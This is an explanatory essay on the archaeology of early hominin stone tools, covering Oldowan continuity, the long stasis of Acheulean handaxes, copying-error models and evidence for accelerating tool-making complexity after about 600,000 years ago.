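A single accidental flake is hard to tell from a deliberate one, but a large collection is easier to judge. *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* distinguishes nut cracking, which targets the nut, from flaking, which targets the stone itself. Braun and colleagues compared collections of hominin tools with stones broken by capuchins and macaques. Some individual flakes were similar, but the collections as a whole differed. By the time of the Oldowan, then, hominins were breaking stone on purpose,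 however they learned to do it.

### Twelve thousand generations of the same tools

Archaeologists have looked for signs of copying in local toolmaking habits. If two groups had the same stone and the same needs but flaked the stone differently, copying would be a natural explanation. In *Archaeology and the Origins of Human Cumulative Culture*, Dietrich Stout and colleagues (2019) analysed tools from Gona in Ethiopia, about 2.6 million years old, and argued that the makers had copied local methods of working a core.

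But people can also develop different habits without copying. All but one of Snyder and colleagues' 28 volunteers came to prefer a particular technique or pair of techniques, although nobody had shown them any. If a few individuals left most of the flakes at each site, their individual habits would make the sites differ. The case for copying would be stronger if an arbitrary local method lasted for many lifetimes.

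Braun and colleagues found that toolmaking at Namorotukunan in Kenya changed little over about 300,000 years. They excavated 1,290 artifacts from three layers, dated to about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years ago. In all three, the makers favoured chalcedony, a fine-grained stone that breaks predictably, far beyond its share of the nearby gravel. They usually flaked a core from one side and rarely turned it. The local climate changed a great deal over this period. Estimated annual rainfall fell from a high of about 855 millimetres in the older sediments to below 300 after 2.75 million years ago. *Earliest Olduvai hominins exploited unstable environments ~ 2 million years ago* similarly reports uniform Oldowan tools across 235,000 years of changing landscapes in Tanzania.

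Unbroken copying could explain why the tools stayed the same for 300,000 years, or about 12,000 generations, but so could reinvention, because stone breaks the same way in every generation. The method is also close to the simplest way to get a sharp edge, so it isn't arbitrary. Hominins may well have learned the preference for chalcedony from one another, but both hypotheses allow for that.

### Did anyone forget how to make tools?

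If hominins had lost the skill of flaking stone and rediscovered it much later, there might be an unusually long gap between the dates of Oldowan sites. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for such gaps among 91 dated African sites. They found four candidates, lasting about 90,000 to 180,000 years.

Key and colleagues used a "surprise test", which compares the site at the edge of a gap with the next five or ten sites on the other side. The test estimates how often a site would be at least that far from the others in time if a single continuous process had produced them all. This frequency is the *p*-value, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as surprising. To avoid counting one group's activity twice, they left out neighbouring sites with overlapping dates, which left 25 sites. They also reran the test with 5,000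 sets of dates drawn at random from within the sites' dating ranges. The lowest *p*-value was 0.0699, so none of the gaps counted as surprising.

The test can miss long interruptions, however, because it assumes that sites become sparser towards the end of a sequence and so allows for wide gaps there. If five sites lay exactly 20,000 years apart, a sixth would have to lie roughly 300,000 years away before the test counted it as surprising. Hominins could also have stopped making tools for 50,000 years, or 2,000 generations, without archaeologists noticing, because they can't date the sites on either side precisely enough.

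Key and colleagues conclude that hominins made stone tools continuously from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago, and they think social learning is the most likely reason. But they accept that repeated loss and reinvention could have left the same record. Their test can only detect long breaks in toolmaking. If young hominins could work out flaking for themselves, every generation would include toolmakers even without copying, and the test would find no break.

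The dates also don't establish whether Lomekwi 3 belongs with the Oldowan. An earlier study by Flicker and Key found that the site's date is close enough to the Oldowan that it could be part of the same tradition. Braun and colleagues compared the tools and found that the Lomekwi 3 technology was distinct from the Oldowan.

### What the Oldowan can show about capacity

Oldowan tools show that some hominins could choose good stone, strike it accurately and recognise a useful edge. Untrained apes have not yet combined these abilities. Snyder and colleagues suggest that working memory, spatial reasoning or coordination improved after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Any of these could have improved gradually and without better copying.

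How long the Oldowan lasted doesn't show that copying had become accurate either. In the model by Enquist and colleagues, a skill that each learner can copy from only one person stays common if 47% of those who fail to copy it discover it alone. In Snyder and colleagues' experiment, 88% of the inexperienced volunteers made and used a cutting tool without help. If early hominins were half as inventive over a childhood as these volunteers were in four hours, the skill could have lasted with little or no copying. Hominins could therefore have made Oldowan tools for a million years whether or not their copying was accurate enough to pass the threshold for transmission.

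There is also little sign of a ratchet. Key and colleagues note that the makers at Lokalalei 2C and at OGS-7, a 2.56-million-year-old site at Gona, were more skilled than expected for their dates. If learners had kept these improvements and added to them, later makers should have started from that level, but many later assemblages are simpler. Good stone or a few talented individuals might explain the high skill at these two sites.

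To show that copying had become necessary, archaeologists need a tool that people can't reinvent alone. Snyder and colleagues expect the first such technology to have appeared after the Oldowan, and they want experiments to identify it.

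## Why did Acheulean handaxes change so little for over a million years?

Handaxes probably changed so little because the basic design worked well and because a maker who wanted a large hand-held cutting tool had few other shapes to choose from. This explains the design's survival better than it explains the lack of a replacement. Researchers have also proposed genes, custom, sparse populations and a limited ability to copy or improve, and the evidence rules out none of these. The stasis was also less complete than it looks, because hominins adopted new flaking techniques and learned to use bone, fire and wood while they were still making handaxes.

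### A tool for half the world

Handaxe makers started with a cobble, a block of stone or a large flake struck from a boulder. They worked around the rim, turning the piece over to knock flakes off both faces, until the faces met in a long cutting edge and the sides narrowed to a tip. Handaxes range from narrow points to ovals and are often more than 10 centimetres long. According to McNabb's *Further Thoughts on Genetic Arguments for Handaxes*, hominins used them mainly as hand-held knives for butchering carcasses.

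Archaeologists have found several hundred thousand handaxes, from South Africa to Wales and from Portugal to China. The oldest well-known examples are about 1.76 million years old, and Key uses statistics to estimate that the technology began about 1.82 million years ago. Most makers had stopped making handaxes by 200,000 years ago. Over that time, *Homo erectus* gave way to larger-brained hominins, who went on making much the same tool.

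Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd argued that culture alone should not produce such uniformity. Handaxe makers probably lived in small, scattered groups. Each learner would have copied a little inaccurately, and the groups had too little contact to even out the differences, so their tools should have diverged as dialects do. Richerson and Boyd suggested that makers might have inherited the design partly through their genes.

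### How much did handaxes change?

*The Acheulean handaxe* (Corbey, Jagich and colleagues, 2016) summarises the usual account, in which handaxes generally became smaller, thinner, less elongated and more standardised. Some studies also found that they became more symmetrical.

Clark, Shipton and colleagues (2024), in *When is a handaxe a planned-axe?*, compared the outlines of 1,097 handaxes from 45 assemblages (sets of tools from one site or layer) in Africa, Europe and the Levant, the region along the eastern Mediterranean. They found no clear trend in outline over time, except possibly in the Levant, where the earliest handaxes were narrower and more pointed than most later ones. Symmetry had no clear trend either, though it may have increased in Africa towards 800,000 years ago. African handaxes did become thinner relative to their width, but the African sample contains too few late handaxes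 to tell whether the thinning continued.

Shape varied more clearly by region. African handaxes were the most pointed on average and Levantine ones the most rounded, with European ones in between. The type of stone, the kind of starting piece and the amount of resharpening did not explain these differences. But handaxe shapes overlap heavily between regions. A statistical procedure assigned 47.4% of the handaxes to the right region, compared with the 43.6% that would have been right if every handaxe had been labelled European.

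Trends are also hard to detect because neighbouring sites can differ so much. *Random walks in handaxe knapping before 1.2 million years ago* (Méndez-Quintas, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes 64 handaxes from two sites 3.5 kilometres apart at Melka Kunture in Ethiopia. Makers removed an average of at least 16 flakes from each handaxe in one layer, but about 40 in another layer at the same site and at the second site. In one layer they used only obsidian, a volcanic glass, and in another only coarser volcanic rock, although both materials were available.

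At one of the two sites, makers mainly used a soft hammer, usually a piece of bone, antler or wood, which can remove thinner flakes than a stone hammer. Archaeologists usually report this technique from sites less than a million years old. Méndez-Quintas and colleagues conclude that makers adapted to their stone and immediate needs instead of steadily refining their work. They contrast this with studies of longer periods and larger areas, some of which found that makers became more skilled. If neighbouring layers vary this much, comparing one early site with one late site could show either progress or decline.

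Makers could also improve their technique without changing the tool's outline much. From about 500,000 years ago, some prepared the striking platform, trimming or grinding the spot where the next blow would land so that the edge wouldn't crumble. Key notes that this takes a stronger grip than any earlier way of handling a core. McNabb cites experiments suggesting that platform preparation isn't intuitive and that people have to learn it.

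In *Regional extinction(s) but continental persistence in European Acheulean culture* (2024), Key and colleagues tested whether hominins in Europe made handaxes continuously and found five regional breaks. Four seem to match northern ice ages, and the fifth came in Iberia soon after handaxes reached Europe about 880,000 years ago. Even so, handaxe-making seems to have continued somewhere in Europe for more than 700,000 years. As with the Oldowan, an unbroken record doesn't prove that each generation learned from the last. In Britain, new arrivals may have reintroduced handaxes after a severe glaciation about 450,000 years ago, yet McNabb found that the shapes from before and after it overlap considerably.

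### Copying errors on a tablet

People can't see differences in size smaller than about 3%, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, so a careful copyist can make a handaxe almost 3% too long without noticing. The next person copies that error and adds another.

*An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation* (Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi, 2012) measured copying error in 200 volunteers, split into 20 chains of ten. Each volunteer saw the previous person's handaxe as a picture on a tablet and resized a second picture to match it. The typical error, measured as a standard deviation, was 3.43%.

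Some errors cancel out, but independent chains still drift apart. If *s* is the typical error, the spread in size between chains after *t* generations, as a proportion of the average size, is

√((1 + *s*²)ᵗ − 1)

With an error of 3.43%, the spread is about 11% after 10 generations and 35% after 100.

Real handaxes vary less than accumulated copying error would produce. Kempe and colleagues examined measurements of 2,601 handaxes from 21 sites in five countries, between 1.5 million and 300,000 years old. The spread was 30% for length and 23% for breadth. In their simulations, which pooled the handaxes of every generation, copying error alone pushed the spread above 30% in fewer than 200 generations, or about 4,000 years. To produce the observed spread over 1.2 million years, the typical copying error would have to be about 0.17%, or a quarter of a millimetre on a handaxe 15 centimetres long.

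McNabb reasonably objects that resizing a picture is not a realistic test of stone-working. But a more realistic test would probably make the handaxes' stability harder to explain, because it would add more ways to make errors. *Considering the Role of Time Budgets on Copy-Error Rates in Material Culture* identifies limits of movement and memory as further sources of error when people make things by hand, and a knapper's stone can also break in the wrong place.

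The experiment makes it very unlikely that handaxe size drifted freely, but it doesn't favour genes over other explanations. Even a very weak preference for useful tools could have kept handaxes about as similar in size as they are. Suppose makers find oversized handaxes tiring and undersized ones awkward, so each generation corrects 1% of its handaxes' deviation from the handiest size. With the same copying error *s*, the spread would settle at *s*/√(1 − 0.99²), or about 24%. This simple calculation counts against Corbey and colleagues' argument that copying errors would have produced substantial variation however closely handaxes were tied to a function.

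Kempe and colleagues add that makers may never have copied size. Each maker could have worked out a comfortable size by using handaxes, in which case one maker's error would not have passed to the next.

### Did handaxe makers inherit the design?

Corbey and colleagues propose that genes only partly controlled how handaxes were made. In their hypothesis, makers inherited a tendency to choose certain stones, work them in a certain way and produce a certain basic form, and then refined the result by learning from others. There are precedents among birds. Long-tailed tits build round nests from thousands of pieces of lichen, moss and spider's web, with little if any social learning. Hand-raised New Caledonian crows make simple tools without ever watching another crow, but they never match the most sophisticated tools of wild crows.

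Their climate argument draws on mathematical models in which social learning does better than inherited behaviour only where conditions change at a moderate rate and learners adjust their behaviour to match. Handaxe makers lived through large swings in climate and spread into new habitats, yet kept the same basic tool. McNabb replies that handaxes work in any environment. A carcass needs cutting up on a cold plain as much as in a warm woodland, so makers had little reason to adapt the design.

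In the late 1940s the archaeologist Hallam Movius noticed that handaxes seemed to be missing from East and Southeast Asia. Archaeologists have since found some in China's Bose Basin, about 1,500 kilometres beyond the boundary he drew. Corbey and colleagues base another argument on these finds, suggesting that hominins there carried the relevant genes but didn't use them until good stone became available. But natural selection can't preserve a behaviour that nobody performs, so mutations would tend to damage those genes over a long period of disuse. Corbey and colleagues consider independent invention a less parsimonious explanation, but it looks more plausible if the task and the material allow only a few workable shapes.

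Corbey and colleagues also point out that tools changed much faster after handaxes disappeared. They suggest that hominins had begun to rely more on social learning and less on genes. If so, the archaeological record would reflect a step change in how hominins acquired skills. But better teaching, more contact between groups or growth past the accumulation threshold could also have caused the acceleration, so it doesn't show that genes had played a larger role before.

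McNabb's main argument for social learning is that young hominins almost certainly grew up watching others make, use and discard handaxes. Experiments also suggest that beginners struggle to reproduce a handaxe from finished examples and do better when they see one being made. With such constant opportunities to learn, McNabb sees no need to explain handaxes by genes that nobody has identified. He accepts that this isn't direct proof. A decisive test would require raising a *Homo erectus* with flint but no one to learn from, which is impossible.

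A genetic explanation would still require the design to be useful. Genes change through copying errors, as learned techniques do, so over more than a million years natural selection would have had to remove the mutations that led to worse handaxes. The same usefulness could have stabilised a learned design.

### What the job and the stone allow

The case for function starts with the requirements of the tool. In McNabb's account, the archaeologists Thomas Wynn and John Gowlett list six of them:

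- a rounded end to hold
- a point or long tip
- a cutting edge
- enough width to support the edge and point
- suitable thickness and balance
- some skew to suit the maker's stronger hand

A tool that combines these features will look roughly like a handaxe whoever makes it. The shape of the starting stone limits the form further. A maker can give a broad, flat flake almost any outline, but will struggle to make an oval from a cylindrical lump of flint.

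If only a limited range of shapes is practical, copying errors should move handaxes back and forth within that range. McNabb looked for this pattern at sites with several layers. Near Casablanca in Morocco, handaxes generally became thinner, wider and less pointed. At the Cave of Hearths in South Africa, they did not change significantly across three layers. At Montagu Cave in South Africa and Tabun in Israel, the differences were real but small. None of this looks like steadily increasing variety. The test is limited because new groups may have arrived between the formation of one layer and the next, and a single layer may mix the tools of many generations.

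The handaxe's usefulness explains well why it persisted, but doesn't mean it was the best tool available. Later people did the same jobs with flakes from prepared cores and with stone points fixed to handles. Hominins could have made those from the same kinds of rock a million years earlier if they had known how. In Derex's terms, refining the handaxe was Type I accumulation. The remaining question is why makers took so long to add a new effect, such as adhesion with glue.

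### Custom, scarce people and limited ability

Finkel and Barkai (2018), in *The Acheulean Handaxe Technological Persistence*, argue that hominins deliberately kept the handaxe the same. In their account, hominins depended on meat and fat from very large animals and needed handaxes to process the carcasses. Because they relied so heavily on the tool, people copied what most others did, and this copying became a social norm. Finkel and Barkai stress that innovation continued in other areas of life.

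Their best support comes from places where old and new techniques occur together. At Jaljulia in Israel, hominins made many handaxes beside a stream between about 500,000 and 300,000 years ago. Rosenberg-Yefet, Agam and colleagues (2025), in *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, examined 65,174 pieces of flint from there. Besides handaxes, they found blades, an unusual kind of scraper and prepared cores that resemble Levallois ones, although other archaeologists doubt the connection. The toolmakers preferred fine, even flint for the prepared cores and often used a coarser-looking, broken-textured flint for handaxes. Their choices were similar in an area about 500,000 years old and one about 300,000 years old. They could evidently learn new methods, but they kept making handaxes.

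Conformity can't explain the whole pattern, though. It makes people within a group alike, but separate groups should settle on different customs. If the same custom lasted on several continents and through changes of species, something besides conformity must have led groups to keep making the same design. The obvious candidate is that the design was useful. A norm is also hard to distinguish from a simple lack of reasons to change.

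An explanation based on sparse populations has the opposite weakness, since it could help to explain why improvements didn't build up but makes the uniformity harder to explain. Sparse populations may lose new techniques faster, as in Henrich's population-size model. The early soft hammer at Melka Kunture could be a local invention that failed to spread, since the makers at the other site mostly used stone hammers. The regional breaks in Europe also suggest that whole populations sometimes disappeared or stopped making handaxes. But small isolated groups should also diverge more quickly than large connected ones.

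Handaxe makers may also have lacked the ability to accumulate improvements. McNabb defends social learning, but suggests that watching without language may have been enough to pass on handaxe-making but not more complicated skills. In the mathematical models, handaxe-making could have passed the threshold for survival while the stock of skills stayed below the threshold for take-off. Stone-working involved more steps after about 600,000 years ago, which is consistent with such a limit having lifted.

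Handaxe outlines are poor evidence for such a limit, however. Brains grew considerably during the Acheulean, but the outlines changed little. Either the larger brains made no difference to learning and invention, or the shape of a handaxe is a bad measure of those abilities. The second seems more likely, since makers could have reached a good design early and had little to gain by changing it.

### Bone, fire and wood

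The rest of the record changed more than handaxes did. Most of these dates come from Key.

| New behaviour | Earliest evidence |
|---|---|
| Systematic manufacture of bone tools | About 1.5 million years ago |
| Fire inside a cave | Between 1.79 and 1.07 million years ago |
| Soft hammers for shaping handaxes | More than 1.2 million years ago |
| Victoria West cores, prepared to yield large planned flakes | About 900,000 years ago |
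| Barbed bone points | About 800,000 years ago |
| Repeated fires in the same places | About 780,000 years ago |
| Platform preparation | About 500,000 years ago |
| Wooden structures, digging sticks and spears | At least 400,000 years ago |

The early date for fire comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. Researchers already had evidence of fire there from a layer about a million years old, including ash, burnt bone and heat-damaged stone. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) tested the bones of small animals from an older layer. Owls had eaten the animals and dropped the bones in pellets, which covered the cave floor and would have burned easily.

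Marin-Monfort and colleagues shone blue light on the bones and looked at them through a red filter, which makes burnt bone glow. They checked the results with infrared measurements that reveal heating above about 537°C. Both methods identified all 32 white and grey bones from the older layer as burnt. The bones lay about 30 metres inside the cave, too deep for a wildfire to reach, so they conclude that hominins brought fire in.

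The date is less certain than the burning. The layer formed between 1.79 and 1.07 million years ago, when the Earth's magnetic field was reversed. Marin-Monfort and colleagues favour a date near the start of this period because the bones lay at the base of the reversed layers and other dating evidence agrees. If the layer formed near the end, the new evidence is only slightly older than the previously known evidence. The layer contained only two handaxes, and neither came from the two excavation squares in which every bone was burnt.

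Hominins who used fire may not have known how to make it. Marin-Monfort and colleagues think they probably collected burning material from wildfires and kept it alight until it went out, and the team found no evidence of cooking. In *Humans Were Using Fire Long Before Scientists Thought Possible, Study Says* (Phelan 2026), the archaeologist Juan Manuel Jiménez Arenas, who was not involved in the study, calls for more direct evidence of what the fire was for. Different groups could also have independently thought of carrying a burning branch into a cave, so fires in two layers don't prove a continuous tradition.

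Woodworking is probably older than the table suggests. McNabb cites a study that found signs of it in plant residues on Acheulean tools from Peninj, Tanzania.

By this rough count, makers added eight new behaviours in about 1.4 million years, or one every 175,000 years. So the stock of knowledge grew, but apparently extremely slowly. Three of the eight appear before a million years ago and five after, which could reflect better preservation of younger sites or a real acceleration. An acceleration wouldn't require a threshold, because growth at a constant percentage rate also adds more behaviours per year as the stock gets larger.

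### Does an unchanging tool imply a limited mind?

People with fully modern minds also keep some tools the same for a very long time. McNabb's example is the steel knife. Makers vary its size, decoration and details widely, but it still has a blade and a handle because the job requires them. Another example is the bone hide-working tool that people share with Neanderthals. The stability of these tools isn't evidence that their users can't invent anything.

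These cases show that stasis in one tool doesn't imply low capacity, but they don't show that handaxe makers had high capacity. While the steel knife has kept its basic form, people have developed furnaces to make the steel and a vast range of other technology. Handaxe makers, as far as archaeologists can tell, added a new behaviour only once in thousands of generations. Limited ability, small populations and the loss of perishable objects could each explain part of that slow growth, but we can't tell from the handaxes how much each contributed.

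Archaeologists can estimate the capacity for cumulative culture more accurately by looking for the most complicated techniques that hominins mastered at each date, even if those hominins mostly made simple tools.

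## Did tool-making complexity jump about 600,000 years ago?

Stone tool-making grew more complex much faster after about 600,000 years ago, but archaeologists have too few well-described early sites to tell whether this was a jump or a gradual acceleration. The date comes from Paige and Perreault, who counted the techniques in tool-making sequences from the past 3.3 million years. Colagè and d'Errico estimated what kind of teaching prehistoric skills required and found no sudden change at any time.

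### Counting the steps

Charles Perreault and his colleagues proposed in 2013 to measure the complexity of tool-making by counting procedural units, which are distinct kinds of action in making a tool. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023) lists 33 of them for stone tools, such as heating the stone so it flakes better, grinding an edge, and using a soft hammer.

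A simple Oldowan flake takes three units. The maker supports the core by hand, hits it with a hard hammer and rotates it to find another edge to strike. A Levallois flake might take seven, those three plus four more. The maker strikes flakes from the rim towards the centre to give the core a gently domed face, removes flakes along its sides to maintain the dome, trims the spot where the final blow will land, and strikes off a flake that runs past the middle of the face.

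Each unit counts once, however often the maker repeats it. The skilled knappers at Lokalalei 2C removed as many as 30 flakes from one core, but Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, credits them with the same few techniques as the makers at simpler Oldowan sites. The count measures how many different techniques a maker had to know, but reflects little of how well they used them.

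You can't identify a particular technology from a high count either. The seven units in the Levallois example are the same seven that Paige recorded at Nyabusosi 18, a site in Uganda about 1.8 million years old. Levallois flaking appeared more than a million years later.

### What could makers do without cumulative culture?

In their 2024 study, Paige and Perreault compared 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites to tools that probably didn't require cumulative culture. The comparison tools came from non-human primates, people with no flaking experience, and an experiment in random flaking, and took between one and six units to make.

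Cracking a nut with a hammer and an anvil takes two units. The most complex primate tool in Paige's dissertation is the brush-tipped probe that chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo use to fish for termites. Paige counted six units for it: fraying the end of a stem, splitting it, separating the fibres, trimming it to length, stripping extra leaves and straightening the brush when it bends.

In Moore and Perston's random-flaking experiment, a knapper struck a core at randomly chosen places where a flake would come off, with no tool in mind. The knapper still produced some pieces that looked like handaxes and cores that looked like early Levallois ones. The most complex result took five units, so five of the seven steps in the Levallois example can come about without a plan. Only the trimmed striking spot and the flakes along the sides go beyond what random flaking produced.

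Hominin tool-making sequences from before 1.8 million years ago had 2 to 4 units, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives 4 to 7 units from then until about 600,000 years ago, and 5 to 18 afterwards. Sequences from the middle period exceeded the baseline only slightly, if at all, but many later ones were far above it.

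Paige and Perreault concluded that by at least 600,000 years ago, hominins relied on a derived form of cumulative culture, meaning one that evolved after the split from other apes. They argue that some tools were by then too complex for an individual to have invented, and that complexity was rising rapidly, as expected when people build on one another's work. They also cite more consistent evidence of controlled fire, hearths and wooden structures from the Middle Pleistocene.

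Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 units to make, which overlaps with the range for *Homo sapiens* at the time. The two species may therefore have inherited the same capacity from a common ancestor, as Paige and Perreault suggest. But the overlap can't show how suddenly that ancestor acquired it.

### How much did growth speed up?

The maximum for each period gives a rough idea of the acceleration. Suppose that the longest sequence grew from 4 to 7 units between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, and from 7 to 18 units since then. If the growth was proportional, like compound interest, the rate is the natural logarithm of the increase divided by the time it took:

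- ln(7/4) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.47 per million years
- ln(18/7) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.57 per million years

Complexity takes about 1.5 million years to double at the first rate and about 440,000 years at the second. Growth at a constant percentage rate can't explain this difference, because it would give the same doubling time in both periods.

But a smooth acceleration can also explain it. If the growth rate had risen steadily from 0.17 per million years at the start to 1.0 at 600,000 years ago and 2.4 today, the longest sequence would still have grown from 4 units to 7 by 600,000 years ago and 18 today, without any sudden change. We can't tell from the averages whether the growth rate rose this way or suddenly tripled.

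The data could also fit two jumps, with the maximum rising quickly around 1.8 million years ago, staying the same for over a million years and then rising again. The first jump depends on a single site, Nyabusosi, where makers reached seven units at the start of the middle period if Paige dated and scored the site correctly. The next increase in Paige's dissertation is at Boxgrove in England, about 500,000 years ago, where makers thinned their handaxes and resharpened the tips in a sequence of nine units.

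Part of the recent growth clearly reflects knowledge and social organisation rather than capacity. Paige's longest sequences all come from the Holocene, roughly the past 12,000 years. One, for blades made in Finland about 10,000 years ago, had 19 units, one more than the maximum in the university's account. Another was for Hawaiian adzes, which a privileged class of specialists made as recently as 200 years ago. These toolmakers had the same kind of mind as people 20,000 years earlier, but some of them had apprenticeships and time to specialise. Paige's longest sequence from before the Holocene had 15 units. Using that figure lowers the recent growth rate to about 1.3 per million years, which is still nearly three times the earlier rate.

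### Few early sites

Only 12 of the 56 sequences in Paige's dissertation are more than 800,000 years old, an average of one for every 210,000 years. With so few sequences, a technique could have existed long before it appears in the sample.

A larger sample is also more likely to include an unusually complex tool. Suppose that one technology in twenty was exceptionally complex in every period. A sample of 12 would include at least one of them 46% of the time, and a sample of 44, the number of later sequences, about 90% of the time. The maximum would then tend to rise even if tool-making hadn't changed. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the median doesn't depend on it in the same way, and the median doubled from 5 units in the sequences older than 800,000 years to 10 in those from 800,000 years ago to the Holocene.

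In their data paper, Paige and Perreault acknowledge other limitations of the dataset. It has no sites from Asia, West Africa or South America. It relies on published descriptions, which tend to focus on the most advanced tools at a site, so a paper on an Acheulean site may describe the handaxes in detail and the simple cores only briefly. It also doesn't record how many artefacts each site produced, which matters because rare techniques are easier to find in large collections.

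Dating is also a problem because the dataset gives ages as ranges, and Paige plotted each site at the middle of its range. A site dated to between 700,000 and 450,000 years ago would be plotted at 575,000, although its makers might have lived well before 600,000 years ago.

To test how much such problems matter, Paige used a statistical model to look for a point where accumulation sped up, then checked the method on simulated data. The best-supported dates were all in the past million years, but Paige couldn't narrow them down with confidence. The result was probably sensitive to uncertain site ages, errors in how technology was measured and the large share of recent sites.

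Stone tools are only part of what hominins made. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that cumulative culture in wooden structures, ropes or nets might have begun earlier without leaving a trace. So 600,000 years ago is the latest possible date for the start of the capacity, and Paige and Perreault allow for an earlier one by writing "at least" in their conclusion.

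### Similar baselines, very different dates

In a dissertation completed two years before the 600,000-year estimate, Paige used similar baselines to date the origin of cumulative culture to about 2 million years ago. That date marked when hominins first made something more complex than the termite probe and the products of random flaking. The sequence from Nyabusosi, with seven units, met this criterion. The 2024 study required sequences to be significantly more complex than the baseline, and sequences like Nyabusosi's overlapped with it too much to qualify. This change in criterion moved the estimated origin by well over a million years without any comparable change in the evidence.

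Neither date is based on a measurement of what one hominin could invent in a lifetime. The novice baseline includes Snyder and colleagues' volunteers, who had four hours to flake stone. A hominin who did so for twenty years might have gone well beyond six units alone, and the true date would then be later than 600,000 years ago. But if *Homo erectus* was less inventive than these volunteers, even five units may have required help from others, and the true date would be earlier.

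The chimpanzee figure is also generous, because Paige combined every step that researchers had seen in the group, and making a single probe may not take all six. Paige defends this by arguing that archaeologists do the same when they piece together a sequence from many artefacts.

### What kind of teaching did the skills need?

Colagè and d'Errico listed 103 innovations from the past 3.3 million years, including tools, ornaments, burials and sea crossings, and considered 19 ways of passing them on. Eight of these ways concern how closely expert and learner interact, from watching at a distance to explaining a task without performing it. Five concern how lessons are organised over time, and six who learns from whom.

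For each innovation, Colagè and d'Errico scored every way of learning from 0 to 4. Within the first two groups, the simplest method that could pass on the whole skill scored 4. For example, if a learner could pick up a technique by watching an expert who deliberately slowed down, that method scored 4 and verbal explanation scored less.

This sort of deliberate demonstration was the most important teaching method from about 2 million to 400,000 years ago. Explanation alongside the action took over as the most important method between about 400,000 and 300,000 years ago. Repeating the same lesson was usually enough until roughly 200,000 years ago, after which more skills required a series of different lessons in a set order. Colagè and d'Errico suggest that explanation had to come before these structured lessons because they depend on good communication.

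They found no abrupt change at any time, and argue that this rules out a single biological change as the origin of modern human cognition. New methods became more common while old ones remained in use. Between 600,000 and 100,000 years ago, people probably used almost every method the researchers listed.

### How strong is the evidence for gradual change?

The scores are informed opinions. Colagè and d'Errico scored the innovations themselves, consulted one to three specialists on each, and then settled the final scores, changing 234 of the 1,957 (12%), mostly by a single point. The agreement is more meaningful because the specialists hadn't seen the original scores. But anyone qualified to score a Levallois flake also knows roughly how old it is, and may expect older skills to need simpler teaching. That expectation could produce a smooth trend by itself.

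None of the 19 options allows for learners who worked out the technique themselves. Colagè and d'Errico infer that learners had to watch from close by to make even the first stone tools. But Snyder and colleagues' volunteers made sharp flakes without watching anyone, so the scores may overestimate how much early hominins needed to learn from others.

The nine time periods differ greatly in length. One runs from 2 million to 600,000 years ago and contains only seven new innovations, while the most recent covers 50,000 years and contains 27. Averaging over the long period would hide a sudden change within it. Colagè and d'Errico report that evenly spaced periods gave consistent results, and they also plotted each innovation separately. But seven innovations in 1.4 million years are too few to show much detail, however the time is divided.

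In one of Colagè and d'Errico's analyses, the periods fall into three groups: before 600,000 years ago, from then until 200,000 years ago, and since. The break at 600,000 years is also weak evidence for a step, because they chose the period boundaries partly to match transitions that archaeologists already recognised.

The analysis also counts each innovation only once, at the date when it became well established. The averages therefore describe newly established skills, and people may have taught older ones differently by then. The dates can also be late. Colagè and d'Errico date barbed bone points to 95,000 years ago, while Key lists the earliest at about 800,000. If makers invented these points once and then lost them, the later date is a better guide to lasting traditions, but it understates how early hominins could make the points.

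Colagè and d'Errico tested whether poor preservation had distorted the order of events. They rated how well each innovation survives and how easy it is to detect, and found almost no relationship between these ratings and the innovation's age. This suggests that preservation didn't seriously distort the order of the innovations on their list, but the test can't account for innovations that left no trace.

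Their list nevertheless supports an acceleration at about the time Paige and Perreault propose. Seven innovations became established in the 1.4 million years before 600,000 years ago, and another seven in the next 200,000 years. The rate therefore rose sevenfold, or fivefold if a type of bone tool dated to exactly 600,000 years ago belongs in the earlier period. So the stock of knowledge may have grown much faster while ways of learning changed gradually. The accumulation models predict this when a slowly improving ability passes a critical value, although a growing population could have the same effect.

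### Were later tools harder to make?

A longer sequence isn't necessarily harder. Muller, Shipton and Clarkson (2022), in *Stone toolmaking difficulty and the evolution of hominin technological skills*, filmed one expert knapper using four technologies, each practised for a similar length of time. The knapper made handaxes, discoids (cores flaked on both faces around the rim), Levallois flakes, and long, narrow blades.

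They timed how long the knapper took to line up and deliver each blow, since people take more care over harder ones. They also measured the striking platform, the part of the flake where the blow landed. A small platform means the knapper had to hit the core very precisely. They measured intricacy by comparing the weight of each flake with the total weight of flakes from the same core. Smaller flakes mean a more intricate process. The table gives the median results, ordered by Colagè and d'Errico's dates for the technologies.

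| Technology | Established by | Time per blow | Platform area | Share of total flake weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handaxe | 1.7 million years ago | 0.60 seconds | 38 mm² | 0.39% |
| Discoid | 1 million years ago | 0.60 seconds | 160 mm² | 0.67% |
| Levallois | 400,000 years ago | 0.53 seconds | 80 mm² | 0.24% |
| Blade | 330,000 years ago | 0.77 seconds | 39 mm² | 0.36% |

Discoids were the easiest to make overall, although they appeared later than handaxes. Levallois flaking was the most intricate method and involved the most frequent changes of hammer. But it required less precision than making a handaxe and less time per blow than any other method. Blades were the hardest to make. About 27% broke off too early or ran too far, compared with 11% of Levallois flakes and 4% of flakes from discoids.

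The order might differ for another knapper, and early handaxes may have been easier to make than the later, finer ones. But the results make it unlikely that a sudden gain in manual skill explains the appearance of Levallois flaking. Levallois makers needed a greater ability to plan and remember a sequence of small removals, which is closer to what procedural units measure.

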